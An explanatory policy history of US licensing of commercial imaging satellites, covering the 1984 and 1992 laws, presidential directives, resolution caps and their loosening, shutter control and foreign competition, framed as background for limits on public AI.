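# Commercial satellite imagery: US licensing, resolution caps and shutter control, and what they suggest for limits on public AI

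## Why does the United States license private imaging satellites?

Commercial satellite imagery consists of pictures of the Earth's surface that private companies take from orbit and sell. Governments are the biggest buyers, but farmers, city planners, oil companies, map makers and newsrooms use it too. An American company needs a federal licence to run an imaging satellite. Congress imposed that rule in 1984 and rewrote it in 1992, in a law that is now part of title 51 of the U.S. Code (2023). The Department of Commerce issues the licences through its Commercial Remote Sensing Regulatory Affairs office (the licensing office). The office is part of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the country's weather satellites.

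The US government has used licence conditions to limit how detailed the pictures may be, which places they may show and when sales must stop. Officials knew before most of the satellites flew that this approach had a weakness, because the government can bind only American firms. Governments that want to limit which AI models the public may use face a similar problem.

### What an image can show

Ground sample distance (GSD) is the width of ground that one pixel covers, so a smaller GSD means a more detailed image. Seen from above, a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide covers 8.1 square metres. At a GSD of 2 m, each pixel covers 4 square metres, so the car fills about two pixels. Halving the GSD quadruples the number of pixels on the car, which is why a change of a few tenths of a metre matters so much.

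Pike (1997), in *Resolution Comparison*, a reference page for the Federation of American Scientists, graded images by what they reveal about vehicles. An analyst may detect that something is there, recognise it as a vehicle, identify its type, or describe it in detail. Pike found that vehicles do not show up at all in images at 5 m and 10 m resolution, can only be detected at 2.5 m, and can be recognised at 1 m. He called 50 cm "marginally adequate" for identification and 25 cm sufficient, with full description possible at 10 cm. Resolutions of 2 m and 0.4 m fall between his steps.

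| GSD | Pixels the car fills | What an analyst can tell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 m | under a tenth of one | Nothing about the car; perhaps a large building nearby |
| 2 m | 2 | Something is there |
| 1 m | 8 | It is a vehicle |
| 0.5 m | 32 | Sometimes, which type of vehicle |
| 0.4 m | 51 | The type, more often |
| 0.25 m | 130 | The type, with confidence |

Even at the 0.25 m resolution in the last row, a person standing in the open would fill just two or three pixels. A person measures about 0.5 by 0.3 m from above, so the image would show only enough to suggest a figure.

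Two other yardsticks roughly agree with this. *EM 1110-2-2907*, a US Army Corps of Engineers manual, gives the rule that a pixel should be half the size of the thing sought. Half the car's width is 0.9 m, close to Pike's threshold for recognition. Intelligence analysts rate whole images from 0 to 9 on the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale. In IEEE's *National Image Interpretability Rating Scales* (2022), a resolution of 1 m corresponds to a 5, 0.5 m to a 6 and 0.25 m to a 7, with 0.4 m on the boundary between 6 and 7. The match is loose because the scale uses the smallest separation visible in the finished picture, which is usually somewhat coarser than the GSD. Washington later set its resolution caps in this range. These are licence conditions that forbid selling images more detailed than a stated GSD, even if the satellite can take them.

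CSIS's *Commercial Space Remote Sensing and Its Role in National Security*, a brief from a Washington think tank, lists the ways a government can buy satellite images. It can order a new image of a chosen place at a chosen time, which the industry calls tasking. It can buy images from a company's archive, either one at a time or by subscribing to the whole catalogue. It can also pay for a period of exclusive access to the images.

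How often a satellite can photograph a place matters as much as how detailed the pictures are. Revisit time is the interval before a satellite, or another in the same fleet, can photograph the same spot again. For the government's Landsat 8 and Landsat 9 together it averages eight days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Landsat 9 and the Future of the Sustainable Land Imaging Program*, and an army can do a great deal in that time. Companies with hundreds of small satellites can photograph the same spot again far sooner, though often with coarser pictures. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) works at night and through cloud because it sends out its own radio pulses. CSIS gives the example of radar images that show rail movements consistent with a build-up of forces near disputed territory, early enough for diplomats to act.

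### Spy satellites and Landsat

For two decades, satellite images belonged to governments, which kept the good ones secret. The United States began its CORONA spy satellite programme in the late 1950s. As late as the early 1980s, only the United States and the Soviet Union had meaningful satellite-imagery capability, according to *Fighting Proliferation*, a book on the spread of weapons.

The officials who ran the secret American satellite programme wanted to hide how much a satellite could see, as well as how its camera worked. The historian Pamela Mack recounts in *LANDSAT and the Rise of Earth Resources Monitoring* that they therefore forbade civilian use of classified technology and also discouraged a civilian satellite built from unclassified parts. In 1966 the Interior Department put pressure on NASA by announcing its own satellite programme, which it lacked the expertise to carry out.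 NASA responded and launched the first Landsat in 1972. It had to design the satellite under restrictions on resolution, which were meant to stop outsiders from drawing conclusions about the secret satellites. The first American limit on resolution therefore applied to a government satellite and protected a secret about cameras, and limits meant to protect things on the ground came later.

Landsat's main scanner had a resolution of 80 m, so one pixel covered nearly the area of a football pitch. The Carter White House's *Presidential Directive/NSC–37* was similarly cautious, allowing remote sensing under conditions that "protect classified technology, deny sensitive data". Within those bounds, the government sold every scene to any buyer at the same price, a policy known as "open skies". This calmed foreign governments that disliked having their territory photographed without permission. Users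 in more than 130 countries had access within five years of the first launch, according to James Vedda, a policy analyst at the Aerospace Corporation, whose *U.S. National Security and Economic Interests in Remote Sensing* (2009) is the best single history of the period.

### The 1984 law and why it failed

By the late 1970s some in Washington thought Landsat could pay for itself. President Carter planned to transfer it slowly to the private sector. The Reagan administration wanted to move quickly, and in July 1984 Congress passed the *Land Remote-Sensing Commercialization Act of 1984*. In *Statement on Signing the Land Remote-Sensing Commercialization Act of 1984*, Ronald Reagan (1984) looked forward to "the successful commercialization of the Landsat system".

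The licence dates from this law, which required anyone under US jurisdiction who wanted to operate a private imaging satellite to obtain one and to run the system so as to preserve national security. The clearest official reason is Congress's finding that remote sensing by private parties "affects international commitments and policies and national security concerns", and that the government therefore had to keep some oversight. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 also obliges each state to authorise and supervise what its private parties do in space.

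Nobody applied for a licence, mostly because of the commercial terms. Congress had extended the open skies policy to private business, so a licensee had to offer its unprocessed data to all buyers on equal terms and publish each offer in advance. It could not sell exclusive images, and its volume discounts could not exceed the savings they brought. These terms ruled out most of what an image company would want to sell, including priority service. The law also barred any guarantee of federal purchases in the contract of the company that took over from Landsat. In operators' favour, Commerce could require a security agency that demanded technical changes to pay the operator's extra costs, though not its lost profits.

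The Landsat transfer went badly. EOSAT, a joint venture of RCA and Hughes Aircraft, won the business by default in 1985, after the White House capped the subsidy and the rival bidder withdrew. Budget fights then left it short of money. Prices had already begun to rise under NOAA, by as much as 600 percent for some products according to NASA Earth Observatory's *Struggles and Success*, and most small customers left. Vedda puts the price of a scene at a few hundred dollars at first and $4,400 at its peak. He also repeats a figure from George Brown, then chairman of the House science committee, that scientists bought up to 70,000 Landsat images a year in the late 1970s and about 300 a year a decade later. In March 1989 NOAA announced that it would switch the satellites off, and only money collected from several federal agencies kept them running.

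Two months before Congress passed the 1984 Act, its Office of Technology Assessment warned that subsidising a private owner could cost as much as running the system, at least until the market grew.

### SPOT and the Gulf War

While Landsat struggled, France launched SPOT in February 1986. Its images had a GSD of 10 m, compared with Landsat's 30 m at the time. SPOT's sales organisation had started work three years before launch, and Vedda reports that SPOT outsold its American competitor by its fourth year. Soviet agencies then began selling photographs with a resolution as fine as 5 m, but only from their archive and none of the Eastern Bloc. In 1991 they added radar images from the Almaz satellite.

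Commercial satellite pictures were far less detailed than those from secret satellites. The Los Angeles Times' *When Satellites Look Down on Us, They Offer Good Options* noted that SPOT could miss objects less than 30 feet across, while American spy satellites had a resolution of inches. The commercial pictures still had political force. After the Chernobyl reactor accident in April 1986, television showed the damaged plant from above, first in a picture from EOSAT and within days in pictures from SPOT.

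The Reagan administration disliked the idea of newsrooms having satellite pictures. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘MediaSats’*, draft licensing rules of early 1986 would have given the Secretary of Commerce almost unlimited authority to impose restrictions on foreign-policy and security grounds. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Commercial Newsgathering From Space* (1987) considered the possibility that news organisations would want their own satellites. For a few years, an American broadcaster could buy SPOT's pictures from a French company, but no American company held a licence to compete.

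The Gulf War of 1991 changed the military's view of civilian satellite images. American forces used Landsat and SPOT images to update their maps, and the Defense Department, which had worried about such images for years, now had a stake in their supply. In testimony to Congress that year, the Geosat Committee (1991), which represented resource companies that used the images, noted the department's growing interest in Landsat-type data.

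### The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992

In the *Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992*, passed that October, Congress conceded that full commercialisation of Landsat "cannot be achieved within the foreseeable future". It handed the programme to the Defense Department and NASA because it considered the data particularly important for national security and research on global change. Landsat kept its "open skies" policy of making data available to all users, while private satellites got different rules, and that separation made a private industry possible.

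A private operator no longer had to treat all customers alike, though it still had to offer any government the unprocessed data about that government's territory on reasonable terms. Operators still needed a licence and had to preserve national security and observe international obligations. They also had to report the satellite's orbit and data-collection characteristics and give notice of any agreement with a foreign buyer. The Commerce Department had 120 days to decide on an application or tell the applicant what was delaying it, and it could not refuse an application to protect an existing licensee from competition.

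Under the 1984 law, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or terminate a licence on his own authority and stop operations at once. The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 required him to ask a federal court instead, though he could still fine a licensee up to $10,000 for each day of violation. President George H. W. Bush (1992), in *Statement on Signing the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act*, welcomed the streamlined licensing but interpreted the Act's provision for review of Commerce's decisions as not covering military and foreign affairs functions.

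About four months after the Act passed, the Commerce Department licensed a start-up called WorldView, a predecessor of DigitalGlobe. Lockheed and Orbital Sciences soon applied as well.

### The 1994 directive, PDD-23

These applicants wanted to sell images with a resolution of about 1 m, detailed enough to recognise a vehicle, and the government had no policy on such sales. President Clinton set one on 9 March 1994 in a secret directive known as PDD-23, the White House's *US Policy on Foreign Access to Remote Sensing Space Capabilities* (1994). Its stated aim was to support American competitiveness in remote sensing "while at the same time protecting US national security and foreign policy interests".

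Samuel Berger, the deputy national security adviser, explained the administration's reasoning in a cover memo. The United States had made a practice of denying exports of imaging systems and not encouraging private satellites that would sell high-quality images. But Russia, France, China, Japan and the European Space Agency now had their own space industries, Israel, India and three other countries were developing them, and the American lead was "eroding". Berger argued that as the technology spread, fewer sources and methods remained truly sensitive, so the old security grounds for withholding exports were harder to defend. He also made an economic argument. The Commerce Department expected an industry worth $5 billion to $15 billion by the turn of the century, though by 1997 its forecast for 2000 was a little over $2.65 billion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

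PDD-23 attached eight conditions to every licence:

- The licensee keeps a record of all satellite tasking for the past year and opens it to the government.
- It does not change the satellite's operating characteristics without Commerce's approval.
- It still needs separate export licences where the law requires them.
- The licence runs for a limited time. The licensee may not transfer it, or let foreign ownership pass a set threshold, without Commerce's permission.
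- The government approves the encryption, so that it can deny outsiders access in a crisis.
- The satellite sends data down in a format that the government can use in a crisis.
- Commerce may order the licensee to limit collection or distribution for a time, the power later known as shutter control.
- The licensee gives notice of significant agreements with new foreign customers, and other agencies may review them.

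Three of the eight provide for a crisis, and none sets a resolution limit. Vedda (2017), in *Updating National Policy on Commercial Remote Sensing*, thinks the drafters were wise to leave out a number, because technology at home and abroad would keep advancing. Individual licences later set specific limits.

The policy presumed that Commerce would look favourably on systems whose capabilities "are available or are planned for availability in the world marketplace", such as SPOT and Landsat, rather than setting a numerical limit. This is an early form of the foreign-availability test, which restricts an American product only where buyers cannot get an equivalent from a supplier outside US control. If a customer in Cairo can buy a 10 m picture from Paris, forbidding a company in Colorado to sell one costs the company money without keeping the picture from the customer.

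The 1994 version was looser than a strict test in several ways. It counted every supplier on the world market, including Landsat, whereas a strict test counts only suppliers outside US control. It also counted foreign systems that were only planned. And it promised only favourable consideration, so Commerce could still refuse.

The United States licensed satellites that were better than their foreign competitors, even though the presumption of approval covered only what the world market already had or expected. As Vedda points out, that limit could have kept American firms following foreign ones. In April 1994, a month after the directive, Commerce licensed Lockheed's Ikonos satellite. SPOT was selling 10 m images at the time. Ikonos reached orbit in September 1999 and became the first commercial satellite to take 1 m pictures. Systems that matched the competition could expect approval, while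 better ones went through case-by-case review and often passed.

Because limits on American firms would not bind potential foreign suppliers, the directive also instructed the State Department to prepare talks with them about "possible mutual constraints on foreign access". It limited exports of sensitive components to slow the spread of the technology, on the grounds that helping other countries "attain autonomous capabilities" was not in the American interest. The White House's public fact sheet, *Foreign Access To Remote Sensing Space Capabilities*, omits both the instruction and the reason for the export limits.

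### Who decides

The Commerce Department grants the licence, writes the conditions into it and enforces them. The Secretary of Defense determines which conditions national security requires. The Secretary of State does the same for international obligations and foreign policy, and the State Department also licensed exports of satellites and their sensitive parts. This division of authority dates from the 1984 law, and Congress kept it in 1992. The licensing provisions give the intelligence agencies no decision-making power of their own. Commerce consults them as "other appropriate" agencies, and they can also work through the Defense Department, which includes the main imagery agency.

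PDD-23 left open whether Commerce may overrule Defense when Defense asks for a licence condition or objects to a licence outright. Berger told Clinton that the agencies disagreed about this, that the statute allowed different readings, and that the directive was "not intended to resolve this issue". The disagreement nearly blocked the directive. State and then Defense raised objections after the first version had gone forward on 3 March, and Berger settled the matter with John Deutch, a senior Pentagon official, the night before Clinton received the final text. They agreed to add a sentence allowing Cabinet secretaries to appeal to the President when they disagreed about interrupting a satellite's service. It did not cover disagreements over the licence itself. Commerce, whose business is promoting trade, makes the licensing decision, while the grounds for refusal come from State and Defense,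 which gain nothing from a sale.

### The government as customer

In April 2003 President George W. Bush replaced PDD-23 with a new directive, NSPD-27, which the White House summarised in *U.S. Commercial Remote Sensing Policy* (2003). The roles of Commerce, Defense and State did not change, but the government now encouraged American companies to build satellites "superior to any current or planned foreign commercial systems". It kept the right to reserve the best resolution or the fastest delivery for itself and for buyers it approved, so a company could build a better satellite than its foreign rivals and still be allowed to sell its best product only to the government.

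The government nevertheless promised to buy. Its 2003 directive told federal agencies to rely on commercial images "to the maximum practical extent" for military, intelligence, foreign-policy, homeland-security and civil needs, and to keep government satellites for what companies could not supply. Congress had barred any guarantee of federal purchases to Landsat's successor in 1984, but by 2003 buying from private operators was central to the policy. The promise was not legally enforceable and depended on appropriations, but the government did fund purchases. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the Defense Department's imagery agency, had already signed purchase contracts called ClearView in January 2003. In September it gave DigitalGlobe a contract called NextView, worth more than $500 million, to help pay for a new satellite with half-metre resolution. A year later, OrbImage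 won a NextView contract worth $500 million.

Space Imaging, which owned Ikonos and had been the first company to sell 1 m images, did not win one of the government's NextView contracts. OrbImage bought it, and in January 2006 the merged company took the name GeoEye. By then the government's purchases could decide which firms survived.

Old habits slowed the change inside the agencies. In their accounts, images from government satellites looked free while commercial images came out of the budget, and many officials expected commercial images to be late and of poor quality. Vedda nonetheless saw substantial progress by 2009. He also found that private operators sold mostly to American and foreign governments, and that no satellite imaging system anywhere had yet turned a profit without a large subsidy. Some years earlier, the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Remote Sensing by Satellite*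 had similarly tied the industry's growth to steady and broad federal support.

One part of the US government licenses American image companies, and another is their largest customer. Vedda thought no customer would expect a company to act against the home country that licenses it and is "probably one of its best customers". These companies therefore have reason to follow the government's wishes even when their licences don't require it.

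## How were resolution caps set, and why were they loosened?

Neither the 1992 Act nor PDD-23 sets a resolution limit, so Commerce wrote the caps into individual licences after consulting Defense, State and the intelligence agencies. It loosened them in large steps: 3 m in 1993, 1 m in 1994, 0.5 m in 2000 and 0.25 m in 2014. Each step let a company sell sharper pictures than any yet sold from an American satellite.

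### From 10 m to half a metre

The US government first limited civilian satellites to a resolution of 33 feet (10 m) or coarser, long before it licensed any company, according to Richelson's *Commercial Satellite Imagery and National Security* (2012), an introduction to a set of declassified documents. France's SPOT matched that resolution in 1986, and Soviet agencies soon sold finer pictures. *U.S. Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Industry* (O'Connell, Baker and colleagues, 2001), a study by the RAND research institute for the Commerce Department, dates Commerce's first licence to 4 January 1993. It went to WorldView, for a satellite that would take 3 m pictures. By the end of 2000 Commerce had granted 17 licences to nearly a dozen firms, some of which never built a satellite.

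WorldView's 3 m satellite, EarlyBird, failed in orbit in December 1997, so the first cap that affected customers was the one on Ikonos. Ikonos was licensed in 1994 for 1 m pictures, which Space Imaging sold from late 1999. Its camera could do slightly better, about 0.82 m (2.7 feet) according to Richelson.

On 6 December 2000 Commerce gave Space Imaging a licence for half-metre pictures from its next satellite. According to *Space*, a short news item (Cole, 2001), the company had to wait 24 hours between taking a picture and delivering it, so that nobody planning an attack on American forces could use it for near real-time targeting. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reported that the delay would begin only with the half-metre satellite. The 1 m pictures from Ikonos had no delay, although a separate limit on pictures of Israel applied to them.

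DigitalGlobe, formerly WorldView, received two licences of its own that month. It had just lost its first QuickBird satellite in a launch failure. In October 2001 it launched the second and flew it lower than it had planned to fly the first, because each pixel of the same camera covers less ground from a lower orbit. O'Connell and colleagues expected a resolution of 0.7 m instead of 1 m. QuickBird achieved about 0.6 m, so the half-metre limit did not yet restrict anything.

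That changed in 2007 with WorldView-1, the half-metre satellite that DigitalGlobe's NextView contract helped pay for. GeoEye-1 followed in 2008 with a GSD of 0.41 m and WorldView-2 in 2009 with 0.46 m, and both could take sharper images than their owners were allowed to sell. Gounari (2013), a market analyst, observed in *Differentiation Engine Restarting for EO Data* that competition over detail slowed once WorldView-1 had reached the limit, while other companies tried to catch up.

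The government had lifted the 24-hour delay by then. Vedda places the change at some point after the 2003 directive, and Kessler's *Leadership in the Remote Sensing Satellite Industry*, a consultant's report written for the licensing office in about 2008, already calls the delay a past requirement. It therefore ended around the time half-metre pictures first came on sale.

Kessler also describes what officials then called the "two-tier" policy. (The 2020 rule uses "tier" differently.) Companies could sell pictures with a GSD of 0.5 m or more to almost anyone, but pictures between 0.5 m and 0.25 m only to foreign governments that the US government had approved one by one. The State Department first had to obtain each government's assurance that it would not pass the pictures on. Few sales can have gone through this channel, because press reports from 2013 and 2014 describe the finer pictures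 simply as reserved for the US government.

### What a cap does to a picture

The satellite collects images at full detail regardless of the cap. Its owner delivers the full image to the US government and makes a coarser copy for everyone else by blending several original pixels into each new one. If the camera's GSD is *g* and the cap is *c*, the copy has (*g*/*c*)² times as many pixels as the original, so doubling the GSD leaves a quarter of the pixels.

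| Satellite | Launched | Finest GSD of the camera | Cap on open sale | Pixels left in the copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ikonos | 1999 | 0.82 m | 1 m | 67% |
| QuickBird | 2001 | 0.6 m | 0.5 m | all |
| WorldView-1 | 2007 | 0.5 m | 0.5 m | all |
| GeoEye-1 | 2008 | 0.41 m | 0.5 m | 67% |
| WorldView-2 | 2009 | 0.46 m | 0.5 m | 85% |
| WorldView-3 | 2014 | 0.31 m | 0.5 m at launch | 38% |
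| WorldView-3 | 2014 | 0.31 m | 0.25 m from 2015 | all |

The resolution cap removed 15 percent of the pixels from WorldView-2's images, which was a nuisance, but it would have removed 62 percent from WorldView-3's and wasted most of what made that satellite worth building. *The Remote Sensing Revolution Threat* (Townsend, 2021), an article by a US Army officer, puts WorldView-3's cost at nearly $600 million. DigitalGlobe asked for a looser cap 15 months before the satellite's launch.

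WorldView-3 also carried a sensor for shortwave infrared, light of a longer wavelength than the eye can see, which is useful in agriculture and penetrates smoke. The cap had a much larger effect on this sensor. It collects at 3.7 m, but the licence barred DigitalGlobe from selling anything finer than 7.5 m outside the US government, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Regulation* (2016), a report on an industry conference. A 7.5 m pixel covers about 56 square metres and a 3.7 m pixel just under 14, so each pixel sold combined four collected ones. Walter Scott, DigitalGlobe's founder, told the conference that the company had to discard three-quarters of its shortwave-infrared data. In fact, it averaged the pixels, which reduces noise and makes the coarse copy worth a little more than a quarter of the original, but customers cannot recover the lost detail from it.

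Scott gave an example in a column for the trade paper SpaceNews in August 2016. During that year's wildfires in Canada, DigitalGlobe sent the Alberta government shortwave-infrared pictures that showed where the fires were burning beneath the smoke. The cap forced the company to degrade them first, and Scott said this had needlessly reduced the firefighters' confidence in their decisions. He did not cite a decision that went wrong as a result. By then, DigitalGlobe's request to sell the pictures at full detail had been pending for more than three years.

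### The 2014 decision

According to Scott, DigitalGlobe first asked in 1999 to sell 0.25 m images. Satellite Imaging Corporation (2013), an image reseller, dates the successful request to 14 May 2013.

The company's main argument was that aerial photographers already sold 30 cm pictures of most of the globe. Its chief executive, Jeffrey Tarr, made the point at a conference in Paris that September, SpaceNews reported. A Google mapping specialist told the same conference that 30 cm was the "sweet spot" for Google's maps. The head of e-Geos, an Italian image company, said that aerial firms were selling pictures of cities at 7 cm, so the satellite rules only favoured one way of taking a picture over another.

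Defense One's *Satellite Firms Want Rules Eased for Intel-Quality Images* (2013) lists further reasons to loosen the caps, several of them from Esri, a big supplier of mapping software to the government. With sharper images, the Forest Service could trace the boundaries between types of vegetation more exactly, the Coast Guard could map the shoreline better, and soldiers could tell a camouflaged tarpaulin from real plants more cheaply. French and Russian companies had also asked their governments for permission to sell sharper pictures.

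No agency opposed the request in public. SpaceNews's report from Paris gives the best counter-argument, though it says nobody at the conference made it. Aerial photographers work locally and must obey the overflight laws of the country below, whereas satellites need no country's permission to pass overhead. A 30 cm aerial picture of Denver therefore doesn't show that a buyer could get one of an air base in a country that closes its airspace, which is the kind of place that worries security agencies.

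Winston Beauchamp, a senior Air Force official for space, recalled at the 2016 conference that loosening the limit had meant convincing risk-averse officials in the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Scott blamed the procedure, which he said let any official block a licence for a new capability. He wanted licences approved automatically on a fixed timetable unless a Cabinet member stepped in. DigitalGlobe's request went to the White House, which consulted Commerce, State, Defense, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. The company had expected an answer by the end of 2013 but did not get one.

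The intelligence agencies then backed the change. On 15 April 2014 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, and Letitia Long, the director of NGA, announced that they had recommended approval. The next day Betty Sapp, who ran the National Reconnaissance Office, backed it too. Her office, which buys and operates the government's spy satellites, had a reputation as a rival of the commercial companies, but she told the conference that it did not want to do anything the companies could do. SpaceNews reported these endorsements and quoted Dutch Ruppersberger, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, who urged the White House not to phase the change in over several years because India and France were "cleaning our clocks right now". Two days before he spoke, Long had said that a phased change was still possible, according to an earlier SpaceNews story.

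DigitalGlobe announced the approval on 11 June 2014, just under 13 months after its petition and 15 years after its first request. It could immediately sell the sharpest pictures from its existing satellites to all customers. For WorldView-3, the new cap was 0.25 m in black and white and 1 m in colour, both finer than the satellite could produce, but it would take effect only six months after the satellite entered service. SpaceNews calculated that this meant May 2015. A Reuters report carried in *北米連携センター定期報告*, the bulletin of the Japanese research agency NICT, counts the six months from the launch, which implies February. Until the new cap took effect, the US government was the only customer for the satellite's sharpest pictures. According to Reuters, a buyer who could previously identify a car could now identify its make.

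Seven weeks later DigitalGlobe (2014) said it would launch another 30 cm satellite in 2016, partly because of the ruling. It had planned to put that satellite into storage.

### The security case for limits

The officials who wanted limits seldom argued in public, but their concerns appear in declassified papers and the work of military writers. As early as 1973, the CIA warned that China could use even Landsat's coarse 80 m images in its missile targeting programme. A 1975 CIA study examined whether foreign governments could identify cities, airfields and missile sites in them. Richelson describes both, along with later fears that satellites would expose secret sites or operations in progress, such as General Schwarzkopf's sweep around the Iraqi army in February 1991, before Iraqi forces were expelled from Kuwait.

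The strongest case for a cap on detail concerns fixed targets. Thompson's doctoral dissertation, *A Political History of U.S. Commercial Remote Sensing, 1984-2007* (2007), explains the reasoning of those who support strict control. A hostile state such as Iran could buy very detailed pictures of an American base in Qatar, identify the command and staff buildings, and aim missiles at them. Because buildings don't move, a month-old picture would be nearly as useful as a new one. A cap on detail would therefore offer some protection, but a 24-hour delay would not.

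The caps may not have done much, but the public record is too thin to show how much they protected. Richelson cites a US intelligence report that militants linked to al-Qaeda used Google Earth, whose images were free to anyone, to help plan a failed car-bomb attack on oil facilities in Yemen in September 2006. Scott wrote in 2016 that the dire risks officials had feared from commercial images "never materialized", but he had images to sell, and a state that used purchased images to choose targets would be unlikely to announce it.

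A resolution cap does little to limit the separate danger from frequent pictures. Townsend points out that WorldView-3 needed at least slightly more than a day to return to a given place and could photograph only an area about the size of Texas each day. That made satellites like it useful for intelligence but only a small risk to troops in the field. By late 2017 Planet, an American company that flies fleets of small, cheap satellites, was imaging the whole Earth every day at a resolution of 3 to 5 m, no finer than the first licensed cap of 1993. On 8 January 2020 Iranian missiles struck al-Assad air base in Iraq, where American forces were stationed, and Planet's pictures showed the damage the same day.

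Townsend argues that Iran could have used these pictures to correct its aim for a second strike. He also grants that they calmed speculation in the press by showing that the damage was limited, and Iran did not strike again. He expects satellites to cover the whole globe continuously at high resolution before 2030. Soldiers could then no longer rely on coarse pictures or the gaps between them.

Synthetic aperture radar worried officials more than ordinary cameras did because it works in darkness and through cloud. According to Kessler, US licensing policy controlled radar data more tightly, especially "phase history data", the raw record of the returning signals, from which an expert can extract much more than a picture. Many in the industry cited these controls as one reason no American company had entered the market. In 1998 the Commerce Department licensed RDL for a radar satellite, but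 in 2017 Vedda still found American firms absent from commercial radar and called the domestic rules an "insurmountable barrier".

Companies in Canada, Germany and Italy sold radar pictures instead, and by the end of 2007 German and Italian satellites were taking them at 1 m resolution. The American restriction therefore did not keep radar images off the market. Washington had lost its own control over them, though friendly governments with similar worries now had some. Canada restricted its sales under a 2000 agreement with the United States, and a 2007 German law requires officials to consider the data, the place shown and the buyer before allowing a sale.

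### Did foreign competition force the change?

People give three explanations for the loosening: that foreign companies already sold equivalent pictures, that Washington expected them to do so soon, and that American companies lobbied a government that was also their main customer. The table compares the American limit with the best foreign satellite pictures at each date. It counts each foreign system from its launch, although sales usually began later, so it tends to overstate how early foreign pictures were on sale. Except for Landsat, the American satellites in the table are those whose pictures were sold under the caps.

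| Date | US limit on open sale | Best American picture on sale | Best foreign satellite pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1986 | 10 m | 30 m (Landsat) | 10 m (SPOT, France) |
| January 1993 | 3 m | 30 m (Landsat) | 5 m or better (Russian archive photographs) |
| September 1999 | 1 m | 1 m (Ikonos) | 1.5 m (Russia) |
| December 2000 | 0.5 m, after 24 hours | 1 m (Ikonos) | 1.5 m (Russia); 1.8 m (EROS A, Israel) |
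| End of 2006 | 0.5 m | 0.6 m (QuickBird) | 0.7 m (EROS B, Israel); 1 m (Kompsat-2, South Korea) |
| End of 2012 | 0.5 m | 0.5 m (GeoEye-1, WorldView-1 and -2) | 0.7 m (Pléiades, France; Kompsat-3, South Korea; EROS B, Israel) |
| June 2014 | 0.4 m at once, 0.25 m to follow | 0.41 m (GeoEye-1) | 0.7 m (the same three) |
| End of 2015 | 0.25 m | 0.31 m (WorldView-3) | 0.5 m (ASNARO, Japan); 0.55 m (Kompsat-3A, South Korea); 1 m (DMC-3, China) |
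| End of 2016 | 0.25 m | 0.31 m (WorldView-3) | 0.5 m (SuperView-1, China; ASNARO, Japan) |
| 2021 | no standing cap | 0.3 m (WorldView-3) | 0.3 m (Pléiades Neo, France) |

Competition from imagery already sold abroad explains the first loosening but little of what followed. By January 1993 the 10 m limit was plainly obsolete, because French and Russian sellers had reached or passed it. *Commercial Satellite Imagery Comes of Age*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reported that when Ikonos was launched in 1999, a joint venture with a Russian firm was already selling images with a ground sample distance of 1.5 m. That was close to Ikonos's resolution but did not match it, and Commerce had granted the 1 m licence five years earlier. The half-metre licence of 2000 allowed far finer resolution than anything on sale abroad.

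The 2014 change came about seven years before any foreign company sold comparable satellite pictures. The French Pléiades satellites collect images at 0.7 m. Sellers advertised them at 0.5 m because the company recalculates the images on a finer grid, which adds pixels but no detail. WorldView-3 collected about five pixels for each one that Pléiades collected over the same ground. *Consumers of U.S. Commercial Electro-Optical (EO) Satellite Imagery* (2013), a survey by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, asked firms and universities what would happen if they could buy only from foreign suppliers. Of the 67 that answered, 44 percent expected worse pictures. Several respondents also said that American restrictions had cost them significant sales, though their industry wanted the restrictions gone. The existing competition in 2014 came from aircraft, which could not reach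 the places that mattered most to the Defense Department.

Fear of future competition fits the evidence better. In November 2013 the Senate intelligence committee urged a prompt review of the request because foreign companies "may soon be able" to match or beat the half-metre limit. In 2001 O'Connell and colleagues had advised Commerce to base its judgments on foreign plans as well as satellites already in orbit, and PDD-23 had already directed officials to take planned foreign systems into account.

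The committee was right that foreign satellites would reach half-metre resolution. Japan launched ASNARO in November 2014, a year after the warning, and South Korea came close with Kompsat-3A in March 2015. Competition at 0.5 m would have justified a cap of perhaps 0.4 m, but the US government loosened it straight to 0.25 m. The Pléiades Neo satellites, which matched WorldView-3, did not launch until 2021.

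France, the most advanced competitor, also had a half-metre limit in 2013. The French and US governments controlled the most active industries in the field, but SpaceNews's reports of 2013 and 2014 do not mention the talks on mutual restraint that PDD-23 had called for. They describe companies on both sides of the Atlantic pressing their governments at the same conference. Thales Alenia Space, which builds satellite cameras, said the French government's first reaction had been favourable. A Dutch intelligence officer said that if other companies offered sharper pictures, he did not think the United States would "stay behind for long". Each company could point to what the other country might do next, and neither government could be sure that the other would keep its limit.

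American export controls may also have helped create the competition. The executives Kessler interviewed said that strict rules on satellites and parts had driven foreign governments to build their own. The executives had a commercial interest in saying so, and O'Connell and colleagues say governments also wanted satellites for prestige, national security and a high-technology industry. France would surely have built Pléiades anyway. Kessler also found that customers trusted American suppliers less, even though American companies could sell most pictures without further permission while foreign governments reviewed sales case by case. Customers remembered the 24-hour delay and feared that Washington would cut them off in a crisis.

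Lobbyists did push for a looser cap, and the government agencies that bought the imagery were unusually receptive. Route Fifty's *Satellite imagery provider gets nod to sell higher res images* (2014) gives DigitalGlobe's 2013 revenue as $613 million and the value of its ten-year contract with NGA, signed in 2010, as $2.8 billion. Spread evenly, that is $280 million a year, or about 46 percent of 2013 revenue. Budget cuts were threatening the purchasing programme behind the contract, and in early 2013 DigitalGlobe had bought GeoEye, its only large American rival. The agencies now depended on one supplier and might have less money to give it. DigitalGlobe's sales to other customers helped to pay for satellites that the agencies also used. The agencies also had reason to want a looser cap because they could share commercial pictures freely with allies, but not pictures from spy satellites.

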